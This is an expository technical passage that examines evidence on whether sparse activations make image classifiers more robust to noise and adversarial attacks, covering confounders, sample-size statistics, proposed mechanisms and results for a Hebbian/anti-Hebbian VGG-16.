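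That is a plausible reason to expect noise robustness, but the paper doesn't test it. It reports accuracy, spiking activity and energy use, with no noisy or attacked images. Its results on CIFAR-10 also show that a sparsity penalty doesn't always make a network sparser. These networks used ordinary trained thresholds:

| Network | Hoyer penalty | Clean accuracy | Spiking activity |
|---|---|---|---|
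| VGG-16 | No | 90.33% | 20.43% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 90.45% | 20.48% |
| ResNet-18 | No | 91.08% | 27.62% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 90.95% | 20.50% |

The penalty cut spiking by about a quarter in ResNet-18 but had no effect in VGG-16. With thresholds at the turning point, it made almost no difference in ResNet-18 either. One possible reason is that the norms use magnitudes, so a strongly negative potential counts as large even though the unit doesn't spike. Because the penalty's effect varies this much, sparsity needs to be measured in the trained network rather than inferred from the penalty's coefficient.

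*Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance*, from August 2026, applies the penalty after the ReLU, where this problem doesn't arise. Its networks predict a whole physical field from a few measurements, for example the flow inside a heat exchanger from conditions at the inlet and the wall. For spiking neurons, the paper proposes penalising only the amount by which a potential exceeds the threshold, which likewise ignores silent units. The heat exchanger results for ReLU networks include these:

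| Penalty | Coefficient | Active units | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.2% | 1.00% |
| Hoyer | 0.0001 | 18.0% | 1.13% |
| Hoyer | 0.001 | 9.0% | 3.09% |
| Hoyer | 0.005 | 4.9% | 5.41% |
| L1 | 0.001 | 18.1% | 0.89% |
| L1 | 0.005 | 12.9% | 7.47% |

The L1 penalty did slightly better at mild sparsity, but its highest setting left almost every unit inactive in the two sub-networks that take the inlet and wall conditions as input, so those sub-networks produced constants. Such a model would score very well on a noise test, because noise in those inputs can't change its predictions. The paper's aims are accuracy, speed and energy efficiency, and its stated contributions don't include tests with noise or attacks.

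This version of the Hoyer penalty has a small constant in its denominator, so it is 0 for a completely silent layer and about 1 for a layer with one active unit. Anyone who uses it for a robustness study should check for silent layers.

### Sparseout's adjustable exponent

Sparseout, Khan and Stavness's variant of dropout, can make activations sparser or denser. During training, it randomly perturbs each activation a. In the simplest case, a becomes a + a^(q/2) or a − a^(q/2) with equal probability. When q is 2, these values are 2a and 0, as in ordinary dropout.

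The exponent q determines which activations change most relative to their size. With q = 1, an activation of 4 becomes 2 or 6, a change of 50%, while an activation of 0.25 becomes −0.25 or 0.75, a change of 200%. With q = 3, the larger activation changes by 200% and the smaller by 50%. Khan and Stavness prove that in a generalized linear model, which has no hidden layers, the perturbation acts like a penalty on the sum of the activations raised to the power q. For q near 1, this resembles an L1 penalty.

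Being able to raise or lower sparsity is useful because an experimenter can compare the standard network with both sparser and denser ones. But Khan and Stavness didn't measure robustness. They reported clean test error for image classifiers and prediction quality for language models, and plotted the Hoyer score only for the digit autoencoder.

In the Sparseout experiments on CIFAR-10, changing q changed accuracy as well as sparsity. Clean error was 7.58% with q = 1.5, 4.72% with q = 2 and 3.63% with q = 2.5, so a robustness test on these networks would compare worse classifiers with better ones. Sparseout also adds noise inside the network during training, and the noise depends on q. This noise may itself make the network more tolerant of noise. One way to separate the effects of sparsity and noise is to train other networks to the same Hoyer score with a penalty that adds no noise. If sparsity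 is what matters, the two sets of networks should be about equally robust.

### Confounders and controls

A confounder is something that affects both sparsity and robustness, or their measurements, and so creates or hides a link between them. Five confounders are especially common in this area.

| What differs | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | A better classifier may keep more accuracy under attack simply because it starts higher | Report both accuracies, and compare networks with similar clean accuracy |
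| Width | The Hoyer score depends on the number of units, and capacity affects robustness | Use equal widths, or at least the width-corrected score 1 − cos θ |
| Normalization | Batch normalization after a ReLU makes zeros nonzero | Use the same normalization throughout, and read activations straight after the ReLU |
| Data augmentation | Training on altered images can change robustness and sparsity at once | Use the same augmentation throughout, or analyse each training recipe separately |
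| Activation scale | Rescaling single units changes the Hoyer score but not the network's function | Divide each unit's output by the norm of its incoming weights, and check the active fraction, which doesn't depend on scale |

Clean accuracy needs more care than the others, because sparsity can change it. If a penalty makes a network sparser, and this lowers its accuracy on clean images and therefore under attack, that loss is part of the penalty's effect. Comparing only networks with equal clean accuracy would leave that loss out. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) explains that controlling for another variable can reverse, shrink or strengthen an association. It is best to report the comparison both with and without controlling for clean accuracy.

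### A correlation that points the wrong way

Suppose a researcher has six networks. Three had standard training, and three trained on noisy images. The numbers are invented.

| Training | H | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.30 | 20% |
| Standard | 0.35 | 18% |
| Standard | 0.40 | 16% |
| Noise | 0.50 | 60% |
| Noise | 0.55 | 58% |
| Noise | 0.60 | 56% |

The correlation over all six points is about +0.89, with a p-value of about 0.02. Along a line fitted to them, accuracy rises by about 8 percentage points for every 0.05 increase in H. Within each group, however, the correlation is −1, and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points for every 0.05 increase in H.

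The pooled figure is positive because noise training raised both sparsity and accuracy. On average, the noise-trained networks have an H 0.20 higher and an accuracy 40 points higher, and this gap between the groups outweighs the small decline in accuracy as H rises within each group. If the within-group trend continued across the gap, noise training would raise accuracy by 48 points at equal sparsity, and the extra sparsity would lower it by 8.

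Pooling groups can also produce a correlation that none of them contains. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data* simulated groups that had different averages but no correlation within each group. The pooled correlations ranged from −0.56 to 0.48.

The +0.89 correlation is useful for guessing which of these six networks are robust from their Hoyer scores alone, since the sparser ones tend to be. But deciding whether to add a sparsity penalty requires the trend among networks with the same training, which is negative in this example. A better design would train standard and noise-trained networks at the same sparsity levels, say from 0.30 to 0.60, so that sparsity no longer indicates the training method.

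### How many networks are enough

Two networks can't establish a correlation. A straight line passes through any two points, so the correlation is always exactly +1 or −1 unless the networks tie on one of the measures. Three networks are barely better, because with three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, the correlation is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. The within-group correlations of −1 in the example would therefore be weak evidence even if the data were real.

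The usual sample-size calculation relies on Fisher's transformation of the correlation r:

C = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

*Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* gives the variance of the transformed correlation as 1/(n − 3), so the approximation breaks down for three networks or fewer. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, the required number is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/C)² + 3.

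If the true correlation is 0.5, C is 0.549 and n is about 29, so a study of 29 networks would find a statistically significant correlation about 80% of the time. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 equally often requires about 85 networks, and 0.7 requires about 14.

The formula can also be solved for the weakest correlation that a study of a given size can reliably detect. For 12 cases, this is 0.73, according to *Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds*, a hearing study that uses the same approximation. For six, it is about 0.92. A non-significant result from six networks is therefore very weak evidence that sparsity and robustness are unrelated.

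Training networks at five levels of a sparsity penalty, with the same six seeds at each level, would give 30 networks and let the researcher compare networks that started from identical weights. Training a standard network and one redesigned network with 15 seeds each would also give 30 networks. This would show whether the difference between the two designs is repeatable, but not whether sparsity or some other part of the redesign caused it.

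NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool for planning studies, warns that the formula assumes both quantities are normally distributed and that sampling a narrow range weakens a correlation. Even if accuracy rises with H, networks between 0.50 and 0.55 may show hardly any relationship while networks between 0.2 and 0.8 show a strong one. In an experiment with chosen sparsity levels, the slope is often more informative than the correlation because it gives the size of the effect, such as 3 points of robust accuracy per 0.1 of H.

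When the unit of analysis is the image, the sample is large, but the observations are nested within networks. One can compute a correlation within each network, apply Fisher's transformation to each, and average the transformed values. The number of networks still limits how far the result generalises.

### Relationships that rise and then fall

A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and sparsity may have an optimum. Take another invented set of networks:

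| H | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 20% | 35% | 40% | 35% | 20% |

The correlation is exactly 0, and the rank correlation is also 0, even though sparsity makes a difference of 20 points. The correlation is +0.96 across the first three networks and −0.96 across the last three, so a researcher who tested only one of these groups would report a result that is right only for that range.

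Such a curve is plausible, since some work on pruned networks distinguishes moderate from excessive sparsity. A plot shows it if there are enough levels on both sides of the peak. With more data, one can fit a curve that includes H² and check whether it predicts the accuracy of new networks better than a straight line.

### Checklist for reading a published claim

- How many separately trained networks are there, and how many distinct levels of sparsity?
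- Did the researchers change sparsity itself, or compare designs that differ in other ways too?
- At which layer, and over which vectors, did they compute the score, and did they choose these in advance?
- Are width, normalization and data augmentation the same for all the networks?
- Does the paper give clean accuracy next to robust accuracy?
- Does the relationship hold among networks with the same training method?
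- Is there a plot, and does it cover a wide enough range to show a peak?
- Would the attack still work on the sparsest network, or could gradient masking explain the result?

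## Why sparser activations might, or might not, resist perturbation

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could link sparsity with robustness. The mechanisms differ in which part of the network has to be sparse and in whether sparsity causes robustness or results from it. Under one of them, a common kind of sparsity would make networks easier to attack.

### Silent units as blocked paths

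The simplest argument is that a ReLU unit well below zero passes on no small change. In a network with one hidden layer, a small change δ in the input changes the output by

the sum over active units of vᵢ × (wᵢ · δ),

where wᵢ holds unit i's incoming weights and vᵢ is its outgoing weight. Silent units don't appear in the sum, so a network with fewer active units has fewer paths for noise.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) make the same point about deep networks in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*. The gradient at a layer's input is a product that includes the derivatives of the activation functions, and a ReLU's derivative is zero wherever the unit is inactive. They conclude that pushing this sparsity to the extreme must increase robustness. This is true if every unit is inactive, because the output is then constant, but a network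 that has fewer active units than another need not be more robust.

Take four small networks, each with four inputs equal to 1 and four hidden units:

- In network A, each unit reads one input, and the output is the sum of the four activations.
- Network B is the same, except that biases hold three of the units at −1.
- Network C is network B with the active unit's outgoing weight raised from 1 to 4.
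- In network D, one unit adds up all four inputs and the other three are silent.

The last column gives the standard deviation of the output when each input has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Network | Activations | H | Output | Change if every input rises by 0.1 | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1, 1, 1, 1] | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | [1, 0, 0, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
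| C | [1, 0, 0, 0] | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | [4, 0, 0, 0] | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Network B passes on less of the change than A, which seems to support the argument, but it also passes on only a quarter of the signal. If later layers need an output of 4, the remaining path needs a larger weight, as in C. Network C is then twice as sensitive to noise as the dense network, A, because independent errors in A's four inputs partly cancel when they are added.

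Network D is as sparse as C but no noisier than A, because its single active unit does the adding. A unit whose weights match a whole pattern, known as a matched filter, works this way. A and D respond identically to small changes, although A's Hoyer score is 0 and D's is 1. The response depends on the combined weights from input to output, which the score doesn't measure.

Silencing a unit can even make the output more sensitive to noise. Suppose two active units receive the same input and have outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Any noise in that input cancels in the output. If one unit falls silent, the noise reaches the output.

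The argument also depends on silent units staying silent. Suppose the three silent units in network B are at −0.05 instead of −1. Raising every input by 0.1 brings each of them to 0.05, and the output changes by 0.25 instead of 0.1. Under the Gaussian noise, each of these units switches on about 31% of the time. H is 1 on the clean input in both versions.

The strength of the attack determines how far below zero a unit's weighted sum must be to guarantee that the unit stays silent. A unit with a weighted sum of −s stays silent under any L∞ perturbation smaller than s divided by the L1 norm of its incoming weights. A first-layer filter with 27 weights of magnitude 0.2 has an L1 norm of 5.4, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 can move its weighted sum by up to 0.17. If that sum starts at −0.1, the unit is not guaranteed to stay silent at 8/255, but it is at 2/255, where the sum can move by only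 0.04.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) makes a related argument about spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. It attributes some of their robustness to sparse gradients, which weaken gradient-based attacks, and reports a trade-off with clean accuracy. But sparse gradients can also hide a network's vulnerability from these attacks without removing it, which is called gradient masking. Evidence that sparsity blocks a perturbation's path through the network therefore needs to include attacks that don't rely on those gradients.

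### Sparsity as a result of robustness

Peng and colleagues mainly argue in the opposite direction. They propose that networks become sparse during ordinary training, with no penalty on their activations, because training favours flat minima. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

Changing the weights of an early layer changes the features it passes to later layers. If the loss hardly rises, the later layers must be robust to this change. Peng and colleagues call this implicit adversarial robustness and measure it by the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden features. A smaller gradient means a more robust network in this sense.

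Their theorem puts a lower limit on sharpness, S, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. In the simplest case,

S ≥ the sum over blocks of the average of [ d × ‖η‖² + ‖g‖² × ‖α‖² ].

Each block is a hidden layer followed by a linear layer, and the average is over training examples. The vector α contains the hidden activations, η contains the gradients of the loss with respect to the hidden units' weighted sums, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. The block's input vector has length d.

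A flat minimum has a small S, so every term on the right-hand side must be small too. For ReLU units, η is zero wherever a unit is inactive, so ‖η‖² equals the number of active units times their average squared gradient. Suppose d is 768 and 300 units are active, with an average squared gradient of one millionth. The first term is then 0.23, and halving the number of active units halves it.

Halving the squared gradients has the same effect without silencing any units. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has tiny loss gradients, so it can satisfy the inequality however dense its activations are. The second term can also shrink if all activations shrink by the same factor, which doesn't change H. To infer sparsity from flatness, Peng and colleagues need to rule out these alternatives. In a vision transformer, they found that the gradients grew during training, which supports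 their case. In the language model T5, the gradients fell quickly at first and then levelled off, so smaller gradients may explain part of the flatness there.

The theorem has other conditions:

- The network trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and its predicted probabilities match the training data closely.
- The simplest form requires blocks that process one vector at a time, with a normalization step that fixes the length of each input vector.
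- For transformers, which process many vectors at once, the result is either a possibly loose bound or requires adding separate random noise to the weights for each vector during training.
- To bring the gradient with respect to the hidden features into the bound, Peng and colleagues add an extra trainable bias to each block's input.

They expect the argument to be weakest for convolutional networks, because a small filter produces a large grid of activations and changes to its weights can disturb that grid only in limited ways. Most of the experiments on sparsity and robustness use convolutional networks.

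One of their experiments separates blocked paths from zero activations. They replaced the ReLU with a function that is flat over an interval of width 3, and shifted it so that units in the flat region output 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero. After they trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, at least 70% of the activations in most layers were in the flat region. Small changes couldn't pass through those units, even though their activations were far from zero.

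The Hoyer score, H, would miss paths blocked by units whose activation function is flat at a nonzero value. If 70% of 3,072 units output 1.6 and the rest output 3, H is about 0.05. Subtracting 1.6 from every activation raises H to 0.46 but leaves the derivatives the same. H is a reasonable indicator of blocked paths only when the flat part of the activation function is at zero, as it is for a ReLU.

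Peng and colleagues also used their theory to make networks sparser. They added the extra biases, kept the normalization scales from shrinking, and replaced the ReLU with a function whose slope increases with its input. They trained each network once.

| Network and data | Active fraction, standard | Active fraction, modified | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 8.7% | 5.5% | Accuracy fell from 77.35% to 76.77% |
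| T5, web text | 29.9% | 18.0% | Loss fell from 4.88 to 4.78 |

These results support their account of where sparsity comes from, but they don't test whether sparser networks resist attacks. The theorem concerns small changes to weights and hidden features, not changes to the input image. Peng and colleagues note that changing shared weights disturbs the hidden features in a correlated way, which doesn't cover everything an attacker could do. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* describes its link between sparsity and adversarial robustness as "reverse and implicit".

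Sparsity and robustness can be correlated without one causing the other. If flatter minima lead to both, H will rise with robustness across networks whose minima differ in flatness, but adding a sparsity penalty to one of those networks might not make it more robust.

### Sparse weights and certified radii

A certified radius is a perturbation size below which no attack can change the classifier's answer. It comes from a proof, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for attacks. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) derives such radii for a classifier that first compresses the image with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the pixels with a smaller set of components, each a weighted sum of pixels, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Sparse PCA restricts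 each component to a small share of the pixels.

Let W be the matrix of component weights and u the weights of a linear classifier that uses the components. The combined weight of each pixel is then an entry of Wᵀu. If m is the margin, the distance of the classifier's score from the decision threshold on the correct side, the certified radii are

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for L∞ attacks, and m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for L2 attacks.

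The L1 norm appears in the L∞ radius because an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can make all the effects add up, moving the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The L1 norm is the dual of the L∞ norm, and the L2 norm is its own dual.

The next table compares evenly spread combined weights, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with sparse ones, (1, 0, 0, 0), on two four-pixel images. The decision threshold is zero. Both sets of weights have an L2 norm of 1, but the L1 norm is 2 for the spread weights and 1 for the sparse ones.

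| Image | Combined weights | Margin | L∞ radius | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | Spread | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | Sparse | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | Spread | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | Sparse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Sparse weights quadruple the L∞ radius and double the L2 radius when the evidence is in one pixel. When all four pixels carry the evidence, sparse weights discard most of it, so the L∞ radius is unchanged and the L2 radius is halved. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity helps only for a given margin, and report that margins stayed competitive in practice.

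They also claim that zeros in W reduce both dual norms, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Both versions of PCA give each component's weights an L2 norm of 1, so setting some weights to zero makes the others larger. In ordinary PCA, the components are also orthogonal, so W stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1. No matrix with rows of length 1 can have a lower maximum, so sparse PCA can't improve their general L2 bound.

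The general L∞ bound depends on the sum of the lengths of W's columns, one per pixel. With two pixels, the dense components (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) give a sum of 2, and so do the sparse components (1, 0) and (0, 1). Sparse components lower this bound only if the weights concentrate on fewer pixels overall.

The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Steunou and colleagues used two tasks: classifying handwritten digits from MNIST, and telling airplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Each sparse component kept about 5% of its weights, or roughly 39 of the 784 pixels in a digit. The classifier was a small network with two hidden ReLU layers, and its clean accuracy was nearly the same with either version of PCA.

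On MNIST, a single-step L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 lowered accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The advantage was smaller under L2 attacks on the digits, and only slight on the airplane and frog images under Square, the gradient-free attack. Sparse projections therefore look useful, especially against L∞ attacks, but only for small classifiers on easy tasks. The certificates don't cover these classifiers, which aren't linear.

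The sparsity here is in the projection matrix W, not necessarily in the activations. If each component depends on only one pixel and all the pixels are equally bright, W is as sparse as it can be, but all the components are equally active and their Hoyer score is 0.

In these certificates, the L2 radius divided by the L∞ radius equals the L1/L2 ratio of the combined weights. For small changes to the pixels, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier whose combined weights are its input gradient, meaning the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels. For a given margin and L2 norm, a sparser input gradient should therefore go with greater L∞ robustness, at least while the same units stay active, but not with greater L2 robustness.

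*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports a matching pattern in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training with larger L∞ budgets raised the Hoyer score of the input gradients, whereas L2 adversarial training and weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not. Even a small L∞ budget, which left accuracy close to standard training, made the gradients sparser and lowered their L1 norm. These scores describe how the output depends on the pixels. The hidden activations could be either dense or sparse and still produce the same gradients.

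### Why concentration can make a network fragile

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that some kinds of sparsity make networks more vulnerable. They study compressible layers, in which a few parts dominate and the rest could be removed with little loss. The dominant parts can be units or filters, which correspond to rows of the weight matrix. They can also be input directions that the matrix stretches by large factors, called singular values.

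The argument uses the operator norm of a layer, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. For L∞ changes, it equals the largest L1 norm of any row of the layer's weight matrix. For L2 changes, it equals the matrix's largest singular value. All four matrices below are 4 × 4 and have the same sum of squared weights, 4. The last column gives the sparsity score of the layer's activations when every input is 1.

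| Weight matrix | Rows in use | L∞ operator norm | L2 operator norm | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 along the diagonal | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A single entry of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One row of four 1s | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Moving all the weight into one row doubles the L∞ operator norm, from 1 to 2 when each row has one nonzero weight and from 2 to 4 when each has four. It also raises H from 0 to 1. But making each row sparser, by concentrating its weight in one entry, halves the norm if the number of rows in use stays fixed.

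Barsbey and colleagues turn this into a bound for each layer. For directions, it is

L2 operator norm ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − s) × (√h / k) × F,

where h is the width of the layer, F is the square root of its sum of squared weights, and k is the number of leading singular values. The remaining singular values make up a share r of the total, and s is the proportion by which the k-th singular value falls below the largest. The bound rises when fewer directions dominate, when the others contribute less, or when the leading directions are less equal. The corresponding bound for rows has the same structure, with an extra factor that shrinks when the weights within each row are sparse.

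For the diagonal matrix, k is 4 and r and s are 0, so the bound is 1, which equals the true norm. For the single entry of 2, k is 1 and the bound is 4, twice the true norm, so a higher bound on sensitivity doesn't by itself prove higher sensitivity.

To cover the whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layer bounds together and correct for alignment, since one layer's strong directions do little harm if they have little effect on the next layer's output. Concentration in one layer can therefore be offset in another. For example, the first layers of networks A and D have L∞ operator norms of 1 and 4, but the output layers reverse the difference, so the two networks are equally sensitive. In a test on two-class digit recognition, the full bound rose and fell with the measured increase in loss under attack, but was about ten times as large.

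Barsbey and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence. In a network with one hidden layer, they held the sum of squared weights fixed and used a penalty to concentrate the singular values. Accuracy under attack fell sharply. As the proposed mechanism predicts, the perturbations lined up more with the dominant directions, and the hidden features changed more relative to their size on the clean image.

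They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the L1/L2 ratio of the filters' weight norms, which in effect raises the Hoyer score of those norms. The networks became less robust as the penalty increased. The share of clean accuracy that survived the attack also fell, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the result. The same happened with two other architectures and two other image datasets. The effect persisted under adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, and when they reused features learned on one dataset to classify another.

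A further experiment separated the effect of concentrating the weights from that of their overall size. Enlarging all the weights made a network easier to attack image by image. Concentrating them in a few rows also made it vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many images. One would expect this if every input shared the same few sensitive directions.

There were exceptions. A standard penalty on row norms, which also shrinks the weights, slightly improved robustness at very low strength but reduced it at higher strengths. An L1 penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from row concentration under L∞ attacks, but not the harm from concentrated singular values under L2 attacks. The L∞ result fits both the row bound and Steunou and colleagues' findings, since in both cases each unit or component takes fewer inputs.

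*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) also reports a benefit from removing individual weights. On two image collections, networks with 80% of their weights removed were more accurate under attack than dense networks at nearly every attack strength. However, the method removes the weights that respond most to differences between types of image, such as photographs and sketches, so the benefit might depend more on which weights are removed than on how many.

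### What each account predicts about H

None of these arguments predicts that H and robustness always rise together.

| Account | Prediction for the Hoyer score of activations | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked paths | Higher H goes with robustness to noise and small attacks if the combined weights stay the same size | Larger budgets, or silent units close to zero |
| Flat minima (Peng and colleagues) | Training that finds flatter minima raises H in ReLU networks | Raising H with a penalty need not add robustness |
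| Sparse projections (Steunou and colleagues) | No direct prediction, since the weights are what is sparse | L∞ robustness should follow the input gradient's score instead |
| Compressibility (Barsbey and colleagues) | Higher H goes with lower robustness if the same few units dominate on every image | Sparse activity that uses different units for different images |

The blocked-path argument is about silent units, which H doesn't count. If this mechanism matters, the fraction of units that are active and how far the silent units' pre-activations are below zero should predict robustness better than H does.

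The compressibility argument needs a different check, because layers that score high on each image can still differ in how sensitive they are to perturbation. A layer with weights of 1 along the diagonal has an H of 1 on any image that activates a single input, and its operator norm is as low as possible for its total weight. A layer with one dominant row also has an H of 1, but it is up to four times as sensitive to L∞ changes.

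Averaging the activations over many images before scoring them can distinguish a network in which the same unit always dominates from one in which different units dominate for different images, because the score stays close to 1 only in the first case. But rescaling single units can distort both this score and the per-image score, and features that share units (superposition) can interfere with each other in ways that neither score detects.

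## Networks built to have sparse, strong activations

In 2022, Cekic and colleagues reported both a Hoyer measurement and robustness results for one image classifier. In 2024, Puranik and colleagues replaced that classifier's hand-designed competition between units with a layer derived from communication theory. Upamanyu Madhow co-wrote both papers, which start from VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

### The Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network, step by step

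Standard networks produce many small activations in each layer. Cekic and colleagues wanted a few large ones instead, which they expected to be harder to corrupt. They changed the first six of VGG-16's 13 convolutional blocks. Each changed block applies weight normalization, a ReLU, divisive normalization and a threshold, in that order. During training, an extra loss term also shapes the filters.

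**Weight normalization.** For a filter w and the patch of input x that it covers, the activation is

y = ReLU( w · x / ‖w‖ ),

where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the filter's weights. A filter can't raise its activation by growing its weights. On the patch (3, 4), the filters (1, 0) and (10, 0) both give 3. The filter (3, 4) gives 5, the highest possible value, because it points in the same direction as the patch. The baseline network also normalizes its weights this way, so this step doesn't explain any difference between the two.

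**Divisive normalization.** This step replaces batch normalization. Let M(l) be the mean activation over all channels at location l, and M_max the largest such mean in the image. Each activation becomes

z = y / (σ × M_max + (1 − σ) × M(l)), with σ = 0.1.

Suppose the strongest location in an image has activations [3, 1, 0, 0], so M_max is 1. A second location has [0.3, 0.1, 0, 0] and a third has [0.03, 0.01, 0, 0]. The divisors are 1, 0.19 and 0.109, and the results are [3, 1, 0, 0], [1.58, 0.53, 0, 0] and [0.28, 0.09, 0, 0]. If σ were 0, all three results would be identical, and faint noise would count as much as a clear edge. The M_max term prevents this, although at σ = 0.1 it suppresses only the very faint locations. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number doesn't change the results, because it scales the activations and divisors equally.

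Each channel has its own threshold for each image, set to keep 20% of its activations. Activations below the threshold become zero. Since the threshold is relative, a channel tuned to vertical edges may still be active at a fifth of the locations in an image with no clear vertical edges.

**The Hebbian/anti-Hebbian cost.** Hebbian learning strengthens a unit's response to inputs that already activate it ("fire together, wire together"), and anti-Hebbian learning weakens it. At each location, the N activations are sorted by size, and training tries to increase

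(average of the K largest) − λ × (average of the other N − K).

Cekic and colleagues set K to 10% of the filters and λ to 0.1. They average this quantity over locations and images, multiply it by a coefficient that falls from 0.0045 in the first block to 0.0005 in the sixth, and subtract it from the classification loss. Because the size of a filter's weights doesn't affect its activation, the cost can raise an activation only by rotating the filter towards the patch, and lower it only by rotating the filter away. With 64 filters, K is about 6, so the cost pulls each of the six strongest filters towards the patch nearly 100 times as strongly as it pushes each weaker one away.

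The cost rewards strong activations more than sparse ones. If six of 64 units are at 2 and the other 58 are at 0.5, the cost's value is 2 − 0.05 = 1.95 and the Hoyer score is 0.20. If all 64 units are at 3, the cost's value rises to 2.7 and the Hoyer score falls to 0. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the cost makes a trained network sparser.

### The Hoyer comparison by block

Cekic and colleagues plot the sparsity of each network as a curve, without printing the values. In all six changed blocks, the new network is sparser across channels than the baseline. According to the vertical axis label, they divide the L1/L2 ratio by the square root of the number of channels, which gives cos θ. The marks on the axis convert to Hoyer scores as follows.

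| Plotted value | H, blocks 1–2 (64 channels) | H, blocks 3–4 (128) | H, blocks 5–6 (256) | Effective share of channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 64% |

The sparsity plot's horizontal axis also suggests where they measured the baseline. Their signal-to-noise plot has the same axis (the image, then twelve blocks), and they define the signal-to-noise ratio on the inputs to each block. If the sparsity plot uses the same activations, the baseline's activations were measured after batch normalization, which removes their zeros.

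This matters because random activations alone could then produce a large gap. With 64 channels, random values would give about 0.56 directly after a ReLU and 0.79 after batch normalization. Keeping only the strongest 20% of each channel's random values would give 0.42. The values 0.79 and 0.42 correspond to Hoyer scores of 0.24 for the baseline and 0.66 for the thresholded layer.

The threshold has this effect even though it compares locations within a channel, while the score compares channels at a location. Keeping a fifth of each channel's locations leaves about 13 of the 64 channels active at an average location. The threshold doesn't determine how those active channels are distributed, so learning can still raise or lower the score. Separating the threshold's contribution from that of learning would require the score of the same architecture before training, which the paper doesn't report.

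### Accuracy against the baseline

The two networks had the same training schedule, and neither saw noisy or attacked images during training.

| Test | Baseline | Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 26.6% | 64.0% |
| L∞ attack, budget 2/255 | 10.4% | 21.5% |
| L2 attack, budget 0.25 | 13.9% | 27.6% |

The new network is much more robust to noise than the baseline, keeping 73% of its clean accuracy compared with 29%, so its lower clean accuracy doesn't account for the difference. Accuracy under attack roughly doubles, but the network still misclassifies almost four in five images at a mild L∞ budget.

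Cekic and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that changes each network's answer. On average, the new network needed a larger one under all four norms they tested (L1, L2, L∞ and L0, which counts how many input values change). But the perturbations are small for both networks. The marks on the L∞ axis stop at 0.004, or about 1/255.

A workshop version of the work, *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022), adds 16 common corruptions and a comparison with a VGG-16 that had adversarial training at 8/255. Averaged by group, the accuracies are:

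| Images | Baseline | Adversarially trained | Hebbian/anti-Hebbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.5% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Four kinds of noise | 36.4% | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| Four kinds of weather | 71.6% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Four kinds of blur | 49.7% | 69.1% | 65.3% |
| Four digital distortions | 54.4% | 59.4% | 72.1% |
| All 16 corruptions | 53.0% | 63.1% | 67.7% |

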